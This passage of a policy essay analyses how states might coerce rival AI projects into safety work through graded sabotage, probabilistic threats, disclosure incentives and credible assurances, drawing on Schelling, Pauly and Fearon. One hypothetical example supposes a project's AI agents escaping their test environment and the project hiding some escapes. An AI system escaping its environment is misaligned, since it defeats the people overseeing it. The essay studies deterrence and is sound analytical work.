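The range disappears if the coercer's heaviest sabotage is too weak. If that sabotage could delay the project by only 11 months, the project would gain half a month on average by dropping all safety work. Punishing skipped tests severely would then push the project into dropping all safety work, the worse violation. If the coercer ignored skipped tests, the project would skip them, gain a month and keep the rest of its safety work. Mookherjee and Png's *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994) similarly finds, in a more general model, that the best policy leaves some very minor acts unpunished.

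A coercer whose sabotage is weak could also look harder for serious violations, as Stigler says states do with serious crimes. If it caught 80% of projects that dropped their safety work, an 11-month delay would again be enough to deter projects from doing so.

Stigler adds that punishing innocent people weakens marginal deterrence, because they gain less by staying innocent. If the coercer in the example wrongly imposed the three-month delay on more than one in six careful projects, a project would do better to skip the tests.

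### The escalation ladder

MAIM already includes graded penalties in an escalation ladder, which starts with espionage and moves up through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. The top rung is wider hostilities, which may threaten things unrelated to AI. According to Abecassis of MIRI, starting low gives the target a chance to back down and lets the coercer find out whether mild measures are enough. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a war.

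Under MAIM, a state moves up the escalation ladder if its rival keeps pursuing dominance. A coercer that cared about safety could instead tie each rung to a specific fault in the project and say which repair would lead it to de-escalate. Nobody appears to have published such a ladder, so this one is only an illustration.

| What the project has done | The coercer's response | How the project moves down |
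|---|---|---|
| Met the standard | Ordinary intelligence gathering | |
| Missed a scheduled test | A complaint and extra inspections | Run the test |
| Failed to run it by the deadline | No more chips from the coercer and its allies | Run the test and explain the delay |
| Trained a system without approval, or barred inspectors | Limited disruption | Stop training, admit inspectors and pass a review |
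| Resumed unapproved training afterwards | Heavier sabotage | The same, with permanent outside supervision |

Marginal deterrence is also the reason the table leaves out wider hostilities. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, warns that a coercive campaign can leave its target with nothing left to lose. A state whose ports and power stations were already in ruins would have little reason to run a safety test.

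The penalty also has to fall in steps as the project repairs its faults. Suppose a project has 12 months of work left and five safety faults that would each take two months to repair. Rivals create a 2% risk each month that the project won't finish, as in the exposure model, and sabotage adds 1% a month for each unrepaired fault. If the project repairs nothing, it has a 43% chance of finishing. If the sabotage risk falls after each repair, repairing all five faults raises that chance to 48%. But if the coercer keeps the sabotage risk at its full level until the last repair, the chance falls to 39%, and a project that cared only about finishing would repair nothing.

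Suspending sabotage during repairs would work much better, raising the chance of finishing to 64%. Even this would not be enough late in the project. With three months of work left, the project would have an 81% chance of finishing if it ignored its faults and 77% if it repaired them all. Repairs also make an accident less likely, so a project that wanted to avoid one would have more reason to make them.

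Some evidence suggests that penalties lose their effect if good behaviour does not lift them. Pauly cites research by Andrew Miller on the International Criminal Court, which has little power to arrest the people it indicts. Armed groups linked to those people substantially reduced their attacks on civilians at first, but the attacks returned to their earlier level when the court did not lift the indictments. Leaders of armed groups are in a different position from a government with a large AI project, but both have to decide whether behaving better will bring relief.

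The milder penalties also have to set a project back substantially. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage barely slowed it, the coercer would have to give up or turn to harsher measures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this as one way deterrence could lead to nuclear escalation.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Sabotage is hard to size precisely. An attack meant to delay a project by three months might delay it by a year, or do nothing. In *Randomization of Promises and Threats*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) suggests making a large threat smaller by attaching a probability to it. A 20% chance of a 15-month delay produces the same average delay as a certain delay of three months.

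Suppose the target gets 0 if it complies, gains 1 if it violates the standard and escapes punishment, and loses X if the coercer punishes it. If the coercer punishes violations with probability q, a violation is worth

(1 − q) − qX

to the target. This is negative if q is greater than 1/(1 + X). When X is 4, any probability above 20% is enough to deter.

Schelling advises the coercer to threaten no more than necessary, because any threat can fail, for instance if the target misunderstands it or is unable to comply. Suppose the coercer gets 1 if the target complies, 0 if a violation goes unpunished and −20 if it carries out the threat. If one target in ten will violate the standard whatever the threat, threatening certain punishment is worth −1.1 to the coercer, which is worse than no threat. Threatening a 25% chance of punishment is worth +0.4.

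The coercer may also carry out a threat by accident. Schelling gives the example of a watchdog that bites people who aren't trespassing. Pauly describes how a German commander threatened in 1940 to bomb Rotterdam and ordered preparations for a raid to make the threat believable. The city surrendered, but his order to hold off reached the air base late, and the bombers attacked. A coercer that stood ready to sabotage a data centre at short notice would run a similar risk.

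A threat to act with some probability is hard to believe if the coercer can decide not to act. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the coercer creates a danger that it doesn't fully control. In his example of two people in a rowing boat, one person's threat to drown them both unless the other rows is not believable. Rocking the boat is more persuasive because the boat might capsize even if neither person wants it to.

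Sabotage between nuclear powers would carry this kind of danger, because neither government could be sure how the other would respond or whether it could stop any fighting that followed. Schelling's argument also limits what Hendrycks and Khoja can expect from strategic ambiguity. A project may well worry about where the line is, but if it doubts only whether the coercer will choose to act, it may conclude that the coercer is bluffing.

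The danger can encourage safety only if the target is able to reduce it. The target could do so in Schelling's Cold War examples, where he suggested that Soviet leaders might see the risk of accidental war rise when they acted aggressively and fall when they relaxed the pressure. An AI project would find this harder, partly because safety work is slow. Schelling imagines exposing both sides to a 1% risk of disaster for each week that the target fails to comply. If the project could comply within a week, the danger would soon be over, but if complying took six months, there would be a 23% chance of disaster even if the project started at once and did everything right.

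A shared risk of war is therefore a very poor way to enforce months of safety work. It is better suited to demands that a project can meet in a day or two, such as stopping a training run or admitting inspectors, although even these would have to be important enough to justify the risk.

The danger could also rise for reasons unrelated to the project, even if the project passed every safety test. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

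Finally, an AI project might escape the danger by finishing. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where retaliation makes a first strike unattractive. A strike with only a 10% chance of disarming the enemy would be worthwhile only if the gain from success were more than nine times the damage from retaliation. Tan expects no retaliation against a state that builds artificial general intelligence and keeps control of it, because that state would dominate everyone else. If a project's leaders believed this and were close to finishing, a growing risk of war could make them hurry.

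### Deadlines and correction periods

A coercer that wants a project to do something has to set a deadline. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that the target can't comply if it has too little time, and doesn't need to if it has too much.

Announcing that enforcement will start on a future date gives projects time to prepare, but they may use it to finish first. A future start date is most dangerous when the safety standard is demanding. In the exposure model, suppose the threat takes effect in 15 months and a project has 12 months of capability work left. The project would still comply with a standard of 12 months of safety work. If the standard were 24 months, it would do only 3.3 months of safety work, less than the 8.5 it would have done with no threat, and finish shortly after the threat took effect.

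A short deadline leaves a project no time to sprint, but it encourages superficial compliance. Schelling notes that an intense crisis can end only on terms that the target can meet quickly, so a coercer may have to settle for a symbolic concession. For example, a project given a few days to make its system safe can produce a reassuring report instead of making the system safer.

The coercer could instead allow a correction period, such as 60 days to repair a fault before any penalty. This protects honest projects from attack over a mistake or misunderstanding. But a reckless project could promise repairs and spend the 60 days getting closer to finishing.

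A coercer could choose between these options by asking four questions:

1. Could the project finish before the threat takes effect? If so, enforcement should start at once, or the standard should also cover systems finished before the start date.
2. How long would an honest repair take? The deadline should be no shorter than that.
3. How long does the coercer have before the project becomes too dangerous or too powerful to stop, and how much of that time does it need to prepare an attack? The difference between the two is the longest deadline it can safely allow.
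4. Can the project pause its dangerous work during the repair, and can inspectors confirm the pause? If so, the coercer can allow more time, because stalling would delay the project itself.

Suppose an honest repair takes 8 weeks, the coercer needs 4 weeks to prepare, and the project could finish a dangerous system in 20 weeks. Any deadline between 8 and 16 weeks would work. If the project could finish in 10 weeks, the deadline would have to be 6 weeks at most, and an honest project could not meet it. The coercer would then have to demand a pause first and the repair later.

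Whether a correction period is useful also depends on the speed of intelligence recursion, which is disputed. If recursion took weeks, as Abecassis fears it might, a project already doing it would have to pause for a correction period to be useful. If it took months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, there might be time for a repair.

Once the coercer relaxes the pressure, it needs a way to ensure that the project completes the slower repairs. Schelling says this takes a pledge, a hostage or a threat that the coercer can resume. He cites a British account of bombing villages to stop tribal raids, in which the terms for ending the bombing included handing over hostages. An AI project could offer assets instead of people, for example by placing some of its chips with a neutral country until it finished the repairs.

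### Penalties for disclosed accidents

A project will usually know about its own accidents before the coercer does. If disclosing an accident brings an attack, the project has a strong reason to hide it, which would prevent anyone else from learning from it.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies how law enforcement can encourage people to report their own harmful acts. Self-reporting has two advantages in the paper's model. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

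The basic condition is simple. Let p be the chance that the coercer discovers a hidden accident, F the penalty if it does, R the reduced penalty for disclosure, and c the other costs of disclosure, such as embarrassment or leaked secrets. A project that cares only about its average loss will disclose an accident if

R + c < pF

Suppose the coercer discovers 30% of hidden accidents and responds with sabotage that causes a ten-month delay. Hiding an accident then delays the project by three months on average. If the other drawbacks of disclosure are as bad for the project as a one-month delay, the project will disclose accidents as long as the reduced penalty for disclosed accidents is a delay of less than two months.

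A penalty just under two months would encourage disclosure without much reducing the total delay from an accident, which would still be about three months. If disclosure brought no penalty, an accident would delay the project by only one month, and the project would have less reason to prevent the next one.

The coercer also benefits from certainty. It can accept a guaranteed, supervised two-month pause instead of a 30% chance of having to sabotage a rival, and the pause is much less likely to start a war.

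But the discount cannot work if the coercer rarely discovers hidden accidents. If it finds only 10% of them, a project that hides one loses a month on average, so disclosure wouldn't be worthwhile even if disclosed accidents carried no penalty. The coercer could protect whistleblowers so that it finds more accidents, reward disclosure (for example, with fewer inspections), or raise the penalty for concealment. If the penalty were equally huge for hiding any accident, though, a project that had hidden a small one would have no extra reason to disclose a large one.

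Near misses are harder still, since often nobody outside the project would find out about them. American aviation deals with this by separating reports from punishment. Pilots who break a rule by mistake can send a confidential report to NASA, which does not regulate them, and can usually avoid a fine or suspension if they file it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A neutral body could collect reports of AI near misses on similar terms, but the coercer would have to accept never seeing some of those reports.

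A project that has already hidden an accident for six months should still have a reason to disclose it. The penalty for disclosure can rise with delay, but it has to stay low enough that disclosing late is better for the project than staying silent. The penalty should rise sharply once the coercer announces an inspection. If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding the accident, the project would still disclose it as long as the penalty for doing so was below eight months. With a fixed two-month penalty, the project could hide every accident until the coercer announced an inspection, then disclose it without facing a larger penalty for the delay.

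## Assuring a project that it will be spared if it complies

A project has no reason to obey a threat if it expects the coercer to attack anyway. Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat of massive destruction can deter an enemy only if it implies a promise not to destroy him when he complies. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he gave the example of a man with a gun, whose threat "One more step and I shoot" gives the other person a choice only if it also means "And if you stop I won't".

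Schelling thought this promise was harder to make believable when the coercer wants the target to do something. A sentry who orders an intruder to stop can keep the promise by continuing to do nothing. But someone who demands that an enemy move back a mile has to promise not to shoot if he moves, and not to demand a second mile. Schelling thought little besides a long record of keeping one's word could make the second promise believable. A safety-conditional threat has the same difficulty, because the project has to keep admitting inspectors and the promise has to last as long as the project does.

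The coercer promises not to carry out the threat if the project complies, which is different from offering a reward or friendship. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) explains that the coercer wants the target to believe both that it is in real danger and that it can avoid the danger by complying. The criminals behind the 2017 WannaCry attack locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each, but gave victims little reason to think that paying would unlock anything. After a week, about 300 victims had paid. Some of the others presumably had backups, so distrust cannot explain every refusal.

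### How much distrust a project can tolerate

In the exposure model, a coercer that breaks its promise has the same effect as leaks from inspections, because both expose a compliant project to sabotage. The limits on leaks therefore also limit how much a project can distrust the coercer and still comply. If defiance brings a sabotage hazard of 5% a month, a project complies with the 12-month standard as long as it expects compliance to reduce the hazard to below about 3.5% a month. Under the 24-month standard, the limit is about 1.8%.

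A project that complies with the 12-month standard takes 24 months to finish, and a hazard of 3.5% a month gives it a 57% chance of being sabotaged in that time. The project might therefore comply even if it thought the coercer would probably attack it at some point. Pauly likewise argues that an assurance doesn't have to be perfect, because a target will gamble on conceding if defiance looks bad enough.

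Leaks and bad faith count towards the same limit. If a project under the 12-month standard expects leaks to add two percentage points to its monthly hazard, it can tolerate only another 1.5 points from the coercer's bad faith. If the total exceeds the limit, the project rushes, as it would under a progress-triggered threat.

### The assurance dilemma

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that targets have good reasons to doubt they will be spared if they comply. Theorists have often taken this promise for granted, because carrying out a threat takes resources and a coercer that has got what it wanted should have no reason to go ahead. Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma: steps that make a threat more credible make the assurance less credible.

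Pauly does not discuss AI projects, so the applications to AI in this section are inferences from his theory. To sabotage a project at short notice, a coercer needs plans, trained people and perhaps hidden access to the project's systems. These preparations make the threat believable, but they remain in place even if the project complies. If the project's engineers find an intruder in their network, they can't tell whether the intruder plans to sabotage the project only if it violates the coercer's terms, or whenever it is convenient.

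The exposure model gives a rough idea of the trade-off.

| Monthly sabotage hazard if the project defies | Highest hazard it accepts while complying, 12-month standard | Same, 24-month standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.8% |

A harsher threat makes the project accept a less reliable promise, but only up to a point. If the coercer doubles the hazard for defiance from 5% to 10%, but its preparations also raise the hazard that a compliant project expects from 2% to 7%, the project stops complying with the 12-month standard.

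The coercer may also be insincere. Japan kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. Similarly, a government that had decided to wreck a rival's AI project could demand inspections just to learn where to strike. But Pauly is more interested in sincere coercers that end up punishing a compliant target. He gives three ways this can happen and a remedy for each, which he tests on the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

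### Entangled demands

A coercer usually wants several things from a rival at once. If it uses the same punishment to demand all of them, the rival gets no relief by giving way on just one. Schelling noticed this with his own children, who would defy him if they saw he was "mad already".

Suppose a coercer wants a project to meet a safety standard and the project's government to give way in a trade dispute. For the target, meeting the standard would be as bad as a two-month delay, and giving way on trade would be as bad as a 12-month delay. The coercer threatens to delay the project by ten months through sabotage unless the target does both.

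- If the target does both, it loses 14 months.
- If it meets only the safety standard, it loses two months and suffers the sabotage as well, which makes 12.
- If it does neither, it loses ten.

The target therefore defies both demands. If the coercer instead splits the same punishment in half, with five months of delay for each demand, the target loses seven months in total by meeting only the safety standard and ten by defying both demands. It therefore meets the standard, which makes the project safer, and the trade dispute continues.

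Pauly calls this remedy "disentangling demands." It would be difficult to apply to AI chips, which governments restrict for many reasons. If the United States withheld chips from a Chinese project over a missed safety test, but was already withholding the same chips over their military uses, the project could not get them back by running the test. The United States would have to withhold something the project could recover by complying, such as a separate quota of chips that depended only on its safety tests. China would have a similar problem if it threatened an American project over safety during a dispute about chip exports, because the Americans might suspect that China really wanted the chips.

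A coercer that separates its demands also gives up the ability to back all of them with its strongest threat. Pauly argues that this sacrifice is a useful signal, because a government that meant to attack anyway would be less likely to make it.

A new dispute may undo even a clean separation of issues. In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees, and in return the United States let $6 billion of frozen Iranian money move to Qatar. Before Iran could use it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. An AI project that had passed every test might similarly lose its protection because of a crisis over Taiwan.

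### Other coercers

A target may trust the state it is bargaining with and still expect an attack from someone else. In 1757 a British garrison surrendered Fort William Henry, in what is now New York State, to a French general who promised it safe passage. France's Native allies had not agreed to the terms and had expected plunder as their reward. Some of them attacked the retreating column, and the French could not stop them.

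China might agree with the United States not to sabotage a careful American project, but the agreement would not bind Russia. Russia might fear the project for its own reasons, or want to set the other two countries against each other. *Contra Schelling* makes the related argument that coercion by powerful states has lost much of its effect because more states now act independently and the issues between them are more closely linked.

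An outsider that attacks projects regardless of their safety weakens the incentive to comply less than a coercer that breaks its word. In the exposure model, a third state's indiscriminate sabotage threatens careful and careless projects alike, so a project can't escape it by defying the main coercer. The project would abandon the 12-month standard only if the hazard from this sabotage exceeded about 8% a month, and the 24-month standard only if it exceeded about 3%. The danger is greater if the third state finds compliant projects easier to attack, for example because it has obtained the inspectors' reports. That extra hazard falls only on projects that comply, so it counts towards the 3.5% limit.

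Pauly proposes managing what he calls spoilers, actors who want more from the target than the main coercer does and can punish it independently. The coercer can win them over, compensate them or keep them out of the negotiations. China might have some success with Russia if it shared inspection results, though the project might well regard that as another leak. The United States would have less success.

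Domestic actors can also undermine an assurance. In 2017 the US Congress passed a sanctions law that restricted the president's power to lift penalties on Russia. If a legislature imposed chip restrictions in the same way, a president who promised to lift them after a successful inspection would not have the power to keep that promise.

### Concessions that reveal new facts

A coercer can sincerely promise restraint and then change its mind because of what it learns. Suppose it knows that a project's AI agents have escaped their test environment twice. It demands a full account and promises to leave the project alone once the faults are repaired. The project then admits to five escapes. The coercer may think that the project is beyond repair, or that anyone who hid three escapes is hiding more.

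No government can be sure how it would react to facts it does not yet have. The project can foresee this, so it has a reason to say nothing. Pauly describes this problem as the coercer losing control of itself.

His remedy is for the coercer to show the target what it already knows, so that the target can concede without revealing anything new. This suits a coercer that only wants a project to stop something, since it can show its evidence and ask for the work to end. But a coercer concerned about safety also wants to hear about failures it hasn't discovered. Pauly observes that a careful suspect under interrogation admits only what the questioner already knows. Similarly, a project shown evidence of two escapes may confess to only those two. Showing the evidence could also reveal who supplied it.

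To learn about the other three, the coercer would have to limit its response before it knew the facts. It could promise reduced penalties for disclosed accidents, which would help with failures both sides could anticipate. For worse surprises, it could promise a procedure, such as a pause in the work and a joint review before any sabotage. It could hardly promise more, because no government would agree in advance to do nothing if inspectors found an AI that was about to escape human control.

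### Power and a reputation for restraint

Military power makes threats more believable, but it may make promises less so, because a strong state can easily demand more later. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that a powerful state can compensate with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its agreements and making no further demands of those who comply.

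They tested this in March 2018 with an online survey of 1,028 Americans, chosen to be representative of the country. Participants acted as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If Washington refused, China would harass American forces in the East China Sea. If it agreed, China promised peaceful relations.

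The researchers randomly varied two details. Experts told participants that either China or the United States was militarily superior in the region. Participants also learned that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam in 2020, and had since either kept to the deal or pressed for more. Participants then rated how likely China was to harass American forces if the United States refused the demand, and if it agreed. Finally, they chose a response, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at any cost.

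| | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Belief in its promise (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

As Cebul and colleagues had predicted, Chinese superiority made people more afraid to refuse but less confident that agreeing would help. The fear had the larger effect, so they became less willing to resist. A record of restraint made people about 13% less willing to resist and did not make the threat seem weaker.

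That last result suggests that a coercer facing the assurance dilemma can strengthen its promise without weakening its threat. Pauly (2019) had similarly argued in his doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't*, that making threats more credible doesn't always make assurances less credible, or vice versa.

The effects in the survey were real but small. China's record explained only about 2% of the variation in how much people believed its promise. The participants were also ordinary citizens with nothing at stake. Cebul and colleagues expect leaders to think harder than the public about what an adversary will do next, and they found similar results among participants who were more like policymakers. Even so, a government deciding whether to expose its most valuable AI project would have much more to consider than one island dispute.

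A coercer's power might also do more harm when its threat is already convincing. The typical participant thought China was about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater strength could still make the threat much more believable. A project that is already sure the coercer can and will sabotage it would learn little from a further show of strength, except that the coercer had become more dangerous.

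No state has a record of sparing careful AI projects, so a coercer would have to build one or rely on how it has behaved elsewhere. It could start with small penalties and lift each one promptly when the project fixed the fault. There is some reason for optimism, because in the survey a single agreement that China had kept for five years was enough to change people's answers.

### Why strong coercers fail

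States usually make coercive demands of much weaker opponents, and the demands usually fail. Pauly cites a success rate of only 36% for stronger coercers. The figure may understate how often coercion works, since a target that expects a threat may give in before anyone makes it.

A target may refuse because giving way would make it look easy to bully. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that a coercer can overcome this by asking for less or by offering something in return. But a strong coercer is more likely to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, and so to offer too little. In his example from 1939, the Soviet Union demanded a naval base, islands and a new border from Finland. Finland refused, although it had little hope of winning a war. The Soviet Union invaded and eventually took more than it had asked for, but perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers died.

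*A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, by Sechser, uses a mathematical model to show the value of promising not to make further demands. The target holds something worth 1, and the coercer demands a share of it. If the target refuses, they fight, and the coercer wins everything with probability p. Fighting reduces a weakly resolved target's payoff by w and a tough target's by a smaller amount, t. The coercer does not know which kind of target it faces.

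If this is certainly the last demand, a weakly resolved target gives up any share up to p + w. If it expects another demand later, it gives up only

p + w − δ(w − t)

where δ is how much it values the future relative to the present. By refusing now, it can pass for a tough target and face a smaller demand next time. With p = 0.5, w = 0.2, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, it would concede up to 0.70 to a coercer it believed would never return, but only 0.61 to one that might. By analogy, a coercer that could convincingly promise never to raise its safety standard might get a project to accept a stricter one today.

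Strength also tempts the coercer to ask for more. In the model, the chance that its first demand fails is

(w − t)² / 2(w + c)²

where c is the coercer's own cost of fighting. If c is also 0.2, the chance is about 3%. Let the coercer become stronger, so that its own cost falls to 0.1 while w and t rise by half, and the chance rises to 7%. War has become cheaper for it, so it takes more risks.

Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for why targets resist, which is that they see no point in giving way because they expect further demands whatever they do. The two explanations call for different remedies. A government worried about its reputation might accept inspections if it could present them as its own idea. Neither that arrangement nor a payment will win over a government that expects to be attacked anyway. Japan's situation in 1941 looks more like the second case. According to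 Pauly, when Japan offered substantial concessions in late August to end an oil embargo, President Roosevelt added two more conditions, and Japan's leaders came to believe that no concession would end it. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain Japan's decision to go to war.

A threat between the United States and China would be less one-sided than most of these examples. Pauly expects promises between equals to be more believable, because a betrayed target can retaliate. If China sabotaged a compliant American project, the United States could do the same to a Chinese one.

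### Making restraint believable

**Public commitments.** A leader could publicly promise to spare compliant projects, in the hope that breaking the promise would be embarrassing. Cebul and colleagues cite a model in which such promises help to end crises because voters punish leaders who break them, but also cite doubts that voters behave this way. Few voters seem likely to punish their government for being too harsh on a rival's AI project. A later government also might not feel bound by the promise.

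A public promise may still have helped in the Cuban missile crisis. The United States pledged not to invade Cuba and also secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. Pauly points to evidence from Russian archives that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was ready to settle for the pledge alone.

But publicity can make it harder for a target to give way. In his thesis, Pauly finds that coercion works better if targets can plausibly deny having conceded. So the coercer might do best to publish its promise as a general rule for every advanced project, including its own, and not disclose which projects changed their behaviour because of it.

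A promise is easier to believe if keeping it requires no further decision. Pauly suggests giving sanctions an expiry date, so they can lapse without any politician voting to reward an adversary. A chip restriction imposed for a missed test could end after 60 days unless inspectors confirmed that the project still hadn't run the test. Sabotage is harder to automate this way, since someone always has to decide not to do it.

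**Joint decisions.** The coercer could agree not to attack unless another state consents. Suppose each of the two states would support sabotage in 90% of cases where a project had broken the standard and, through error or bad faith, in 40% of cases where it had complied. If they judge independently, the rule for combining their decisions greatly affects how often violators and compliant projects are sabotaged.

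| Who can order sabotage | Chance that a violator is attacked | Chance that a compliant project is attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One state alone | 90% | 40% |
| Either of two states | 99% | 64% |
| Only both together | 81% | 16% |

Requiring a second state to agree before the coercer carries out its threat weakens the threat slightly but makes the promise to spare a compliant project much more credible. The second state must decide independently, because an ally that always votes with the coercer adds nothing. Giving a veto to the target's own government would make the promise fully credible but the threat worthless. The second state would therefore have to be tolerable to both sides and willing to offend either, and such states may be scarce.

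If the coercer publishes the tests a project must pass, outsiders can see whether the coercer has kept its word, and it can start to earn a reputation for restraint. Published tests also make it harder to punish a project over an unrelated quarrel on the pretext of a safety violation.

Such an assurance seems to conflict with Hendrycks and Khoja's case for ambiguity, since a project can't rely on a promise whose conditions it doesn't know. But a coercer could specify what a project must do to be spared and stay vague about what happens if it does less. For example, it might guarantee to spare any project that completes a published list of tests and admits inspectors, and say only that it will consider its options otherwise. Cautious projects would then know how to be spared, without careless ones learning how much they could get away with.

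The coercer would also have to promise not to lengthen the list for projects already under way. Otherwise, a project that complied could face further demands, which Schelling calls the second mile. AI changes too quickly for any list to stay adequate, so a sensible coercer might have to break that promise. Revising the list on a fixed schedule, with engineers from both sides involved, would at least make the changes more predictable.

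### Whether covert sabotage can carry an assurance

Covert sabotage appeals to a coercer because the target's government is under less pressure to retaliate if nobody can prove who was responsible. But a promise to spare a project that complies offers little assurance if the project can't tell whether it has been sabotaged. Faulty chips, software bugs and power failures already disrupt large training runs, and a well-disguised attack would look like one of these.

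Even an honest coercer could lose a project's trust if the project has a run of ordinary setbacks. Imagine a compliant project that thinks there is a 20% chance that the coercer is secretly attacking everyone. Ordinary faults cause a serious setback in 4% of months, and secret attacks would raise this to 12%. After one setback, the project puts the chance that the coercer is cheating at 43%. A second setback the next month raises it to 69%, and a third to 87%. A month without a setback lowers the figure, but only slightly.

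In the exposure model, a project at the start of its work abandons the 12-month standard once it is about 82% sure that the coercer will sabotage it at the full rate even if it complies. It abandons the 24-month standard at 57%. Two or three months of bad luck could therefore make a careful project rush, even though nobody had sabotaged it.

The opposite mistake, taking a real attack for an accident, would undermine the threat. A careless project that blamed an attack on a faulty cooling system would replace the system and carry on as before. The attack would delay the project but give it no reason to work more safely. Pauly would call this brute force, because it does not depend on the target making a choice.

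A third state could also exploit the uncertainty. If Russia wanted to wreck an understanding between China and an American project, it could sabotage the project and let China take the blame.

The coercer could reduce the confusion by privately telling the target about each attack and the violation that prompted it, while denying the attacks in public. This would keep some of the advantage of secrecy but also help the target find and fix the weakness the coercer had used. The target could easily believe a private admission, since few governments would claim an attack they had not made, but it would find a denial much harder to believe, because a coercer that had broken its promise would also deny the attack.

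The two sides could investigate unexplained failures together, but the project would have to show a potential attacker exactly how its systems had failed. A neutral laboratory might investigate instead. The coercer could also promise to warn the project before any sabotage. If an attack then came without warning, either the coercer had broken its promise or someone else was responsible, and the project still could not be sure which.

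A coercer that wants a project to believe its promise would do better to punish most violations with penalties the project can see, such as withholding chips. The project knows when the chips stop arriving and when they start again. If the coercer reserves sabotage for the worst violations, it can hide the sabotage from the public, but it has to make sure the project knows who did it and why.

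## When the coercer also fears a safe and powerful rival

A coercer that fears domination as well as accidents may not want to spare a careful project. Suppose an American project passes every safety test and is about to finish an AI that does exactly what Washington tells it. A Chinese government that worried about American power might be more inclined to attack the project, because a careful project is the most likely to succeed.

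The most serious objection to a safety-conditional threat is that the coercer promises to spare safe projects but may most want to stop a safe project with a very powerful AI. If that project's leaders realise this, they won't believe the promise and will rush.

### Where the two fears conflict

Much depends on whether the rival's AI would be decisive, meaning that its owner could get its way indefinitely in everything that matters. The table shows which fear would give the coercer a reason to attack.

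| | AI is not decisive | AI is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| **Project is safe** | Neither | Domination |
| **Project is unsafe** | Loss of control | Both |

A safety-conditional threat is a threat to attack any unsafe project, paired with a promise to spare safe ones. A coercer that feared only domination would attack only decisive projects, whether or not they were safe. If it made a safety-conditional threat, its promise would be false for a safe project that was decisive, and it would be bluffing against an unsafe project that was not.

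Most coercers would presumably fear both a rival losing control of its AI and a rival using its AI to dominate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coercer assigns a loss of 100 to the first outcome and 60 to the second. As in the exposure model, a project that rushes has a 26% risk of an accident when it finishes, and one that meets the 12-month safety standard has a 4.5% risk. If the coercer sees an even chance that a rival with a working AI would dominate it, its expected loss is 48 if the rushed project finishes and 33 if the safer one does, so safety work reduces the expected loss by less than a third.

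The coercer attacks a project if it expects to lose more by leaving it alone than by attacking. For simplicity, assume an attack always ends the danger. The coercer's choice depends on how likely it thinks domination is.

| Cost of an attack | Attacks neither project | Attacks only the careless one | Attacks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Never | Chance of domination below 27% | Above 27% |
| 40 | Below 32% | 32% to 62% | Above 62% |

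If attacking has few downsides for the coercer, it will keep its promise to spare a safe project only when it thinks the project is fairly unlikely to dominate it. If attacking has serious downsides, the risk of an accident is not enough to make the coercer attack. Some fear of domination then makes its threat against unsafe projects believable, but with too much fear it would attack safe projects as well.

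### Promises made before power shifts

A rival could respond by promising not to dominate anyone. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* helps explain why this might not work. War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why they may fail, and Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both to AI.

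One reason is private information. States know their own strength better than their rivals do, and they have an incentive to mislead those rivals. The Soviet Union, for instance, supposedly flew the same planes over a parade more than once to make its air force look bigger. Inspection could help, although Delaney warns that a state might become more worried as it learned more about a rival's AI.

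The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to the settlement. Inspection does little to fix this, because inspectors can't see what a government will want in three years. States that break treaties usually lose trade and military cooperation, but a state with a decisive AI could ignore such penalties.

Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large shift in power can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other. Suppose states A and B share something that yields 100 this year and 300 over all later years. They are equally strong, and a war now would give the winner everything but cost each side 10. B therefore expects 190 from fighting:

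0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190

An equal split would give each state 200, so both prefer it to war. But next year A will finish an AI so powerful that B could never win, and A could then take the whole 300. If B expects this, then even if A gives up everything it has this year, peace is worth at most 100 to B, so B attacks now.

A would promise B half of the later 300 to avoid a war, but next year A will have no reason to keep that promise. If they split this year's yield equally, B has to be 93% sure that A will keep its word to prefer peace to war. If war cost each side 100 instead of 10, B would need to be only 33% sure.

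The same figures apply to sabotage that reduces B's payoff by 10 and leaves the two states equal, since B would again end up with 190. If B can attack deniably and lose little by it, A's promise therefore has to be very reliable to dissuade B. Making A's AI safer doesn't help B in this example, because it only makes the shift in power more likely.

### Adding a second condition

A coercer could keep its safety condition and add a second one to guard against domination. For example, it could demand parity in capability and spare a safe project only while the project's lead stayed below three months.

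This resembles a progress-triggered threat, except that pausing for tests lets the rival catch up, which reduces the danger. A project nine months ahead would have to give up six months of its lead anyway, and it could use that time to complete half the work for a 12-month safety standard.

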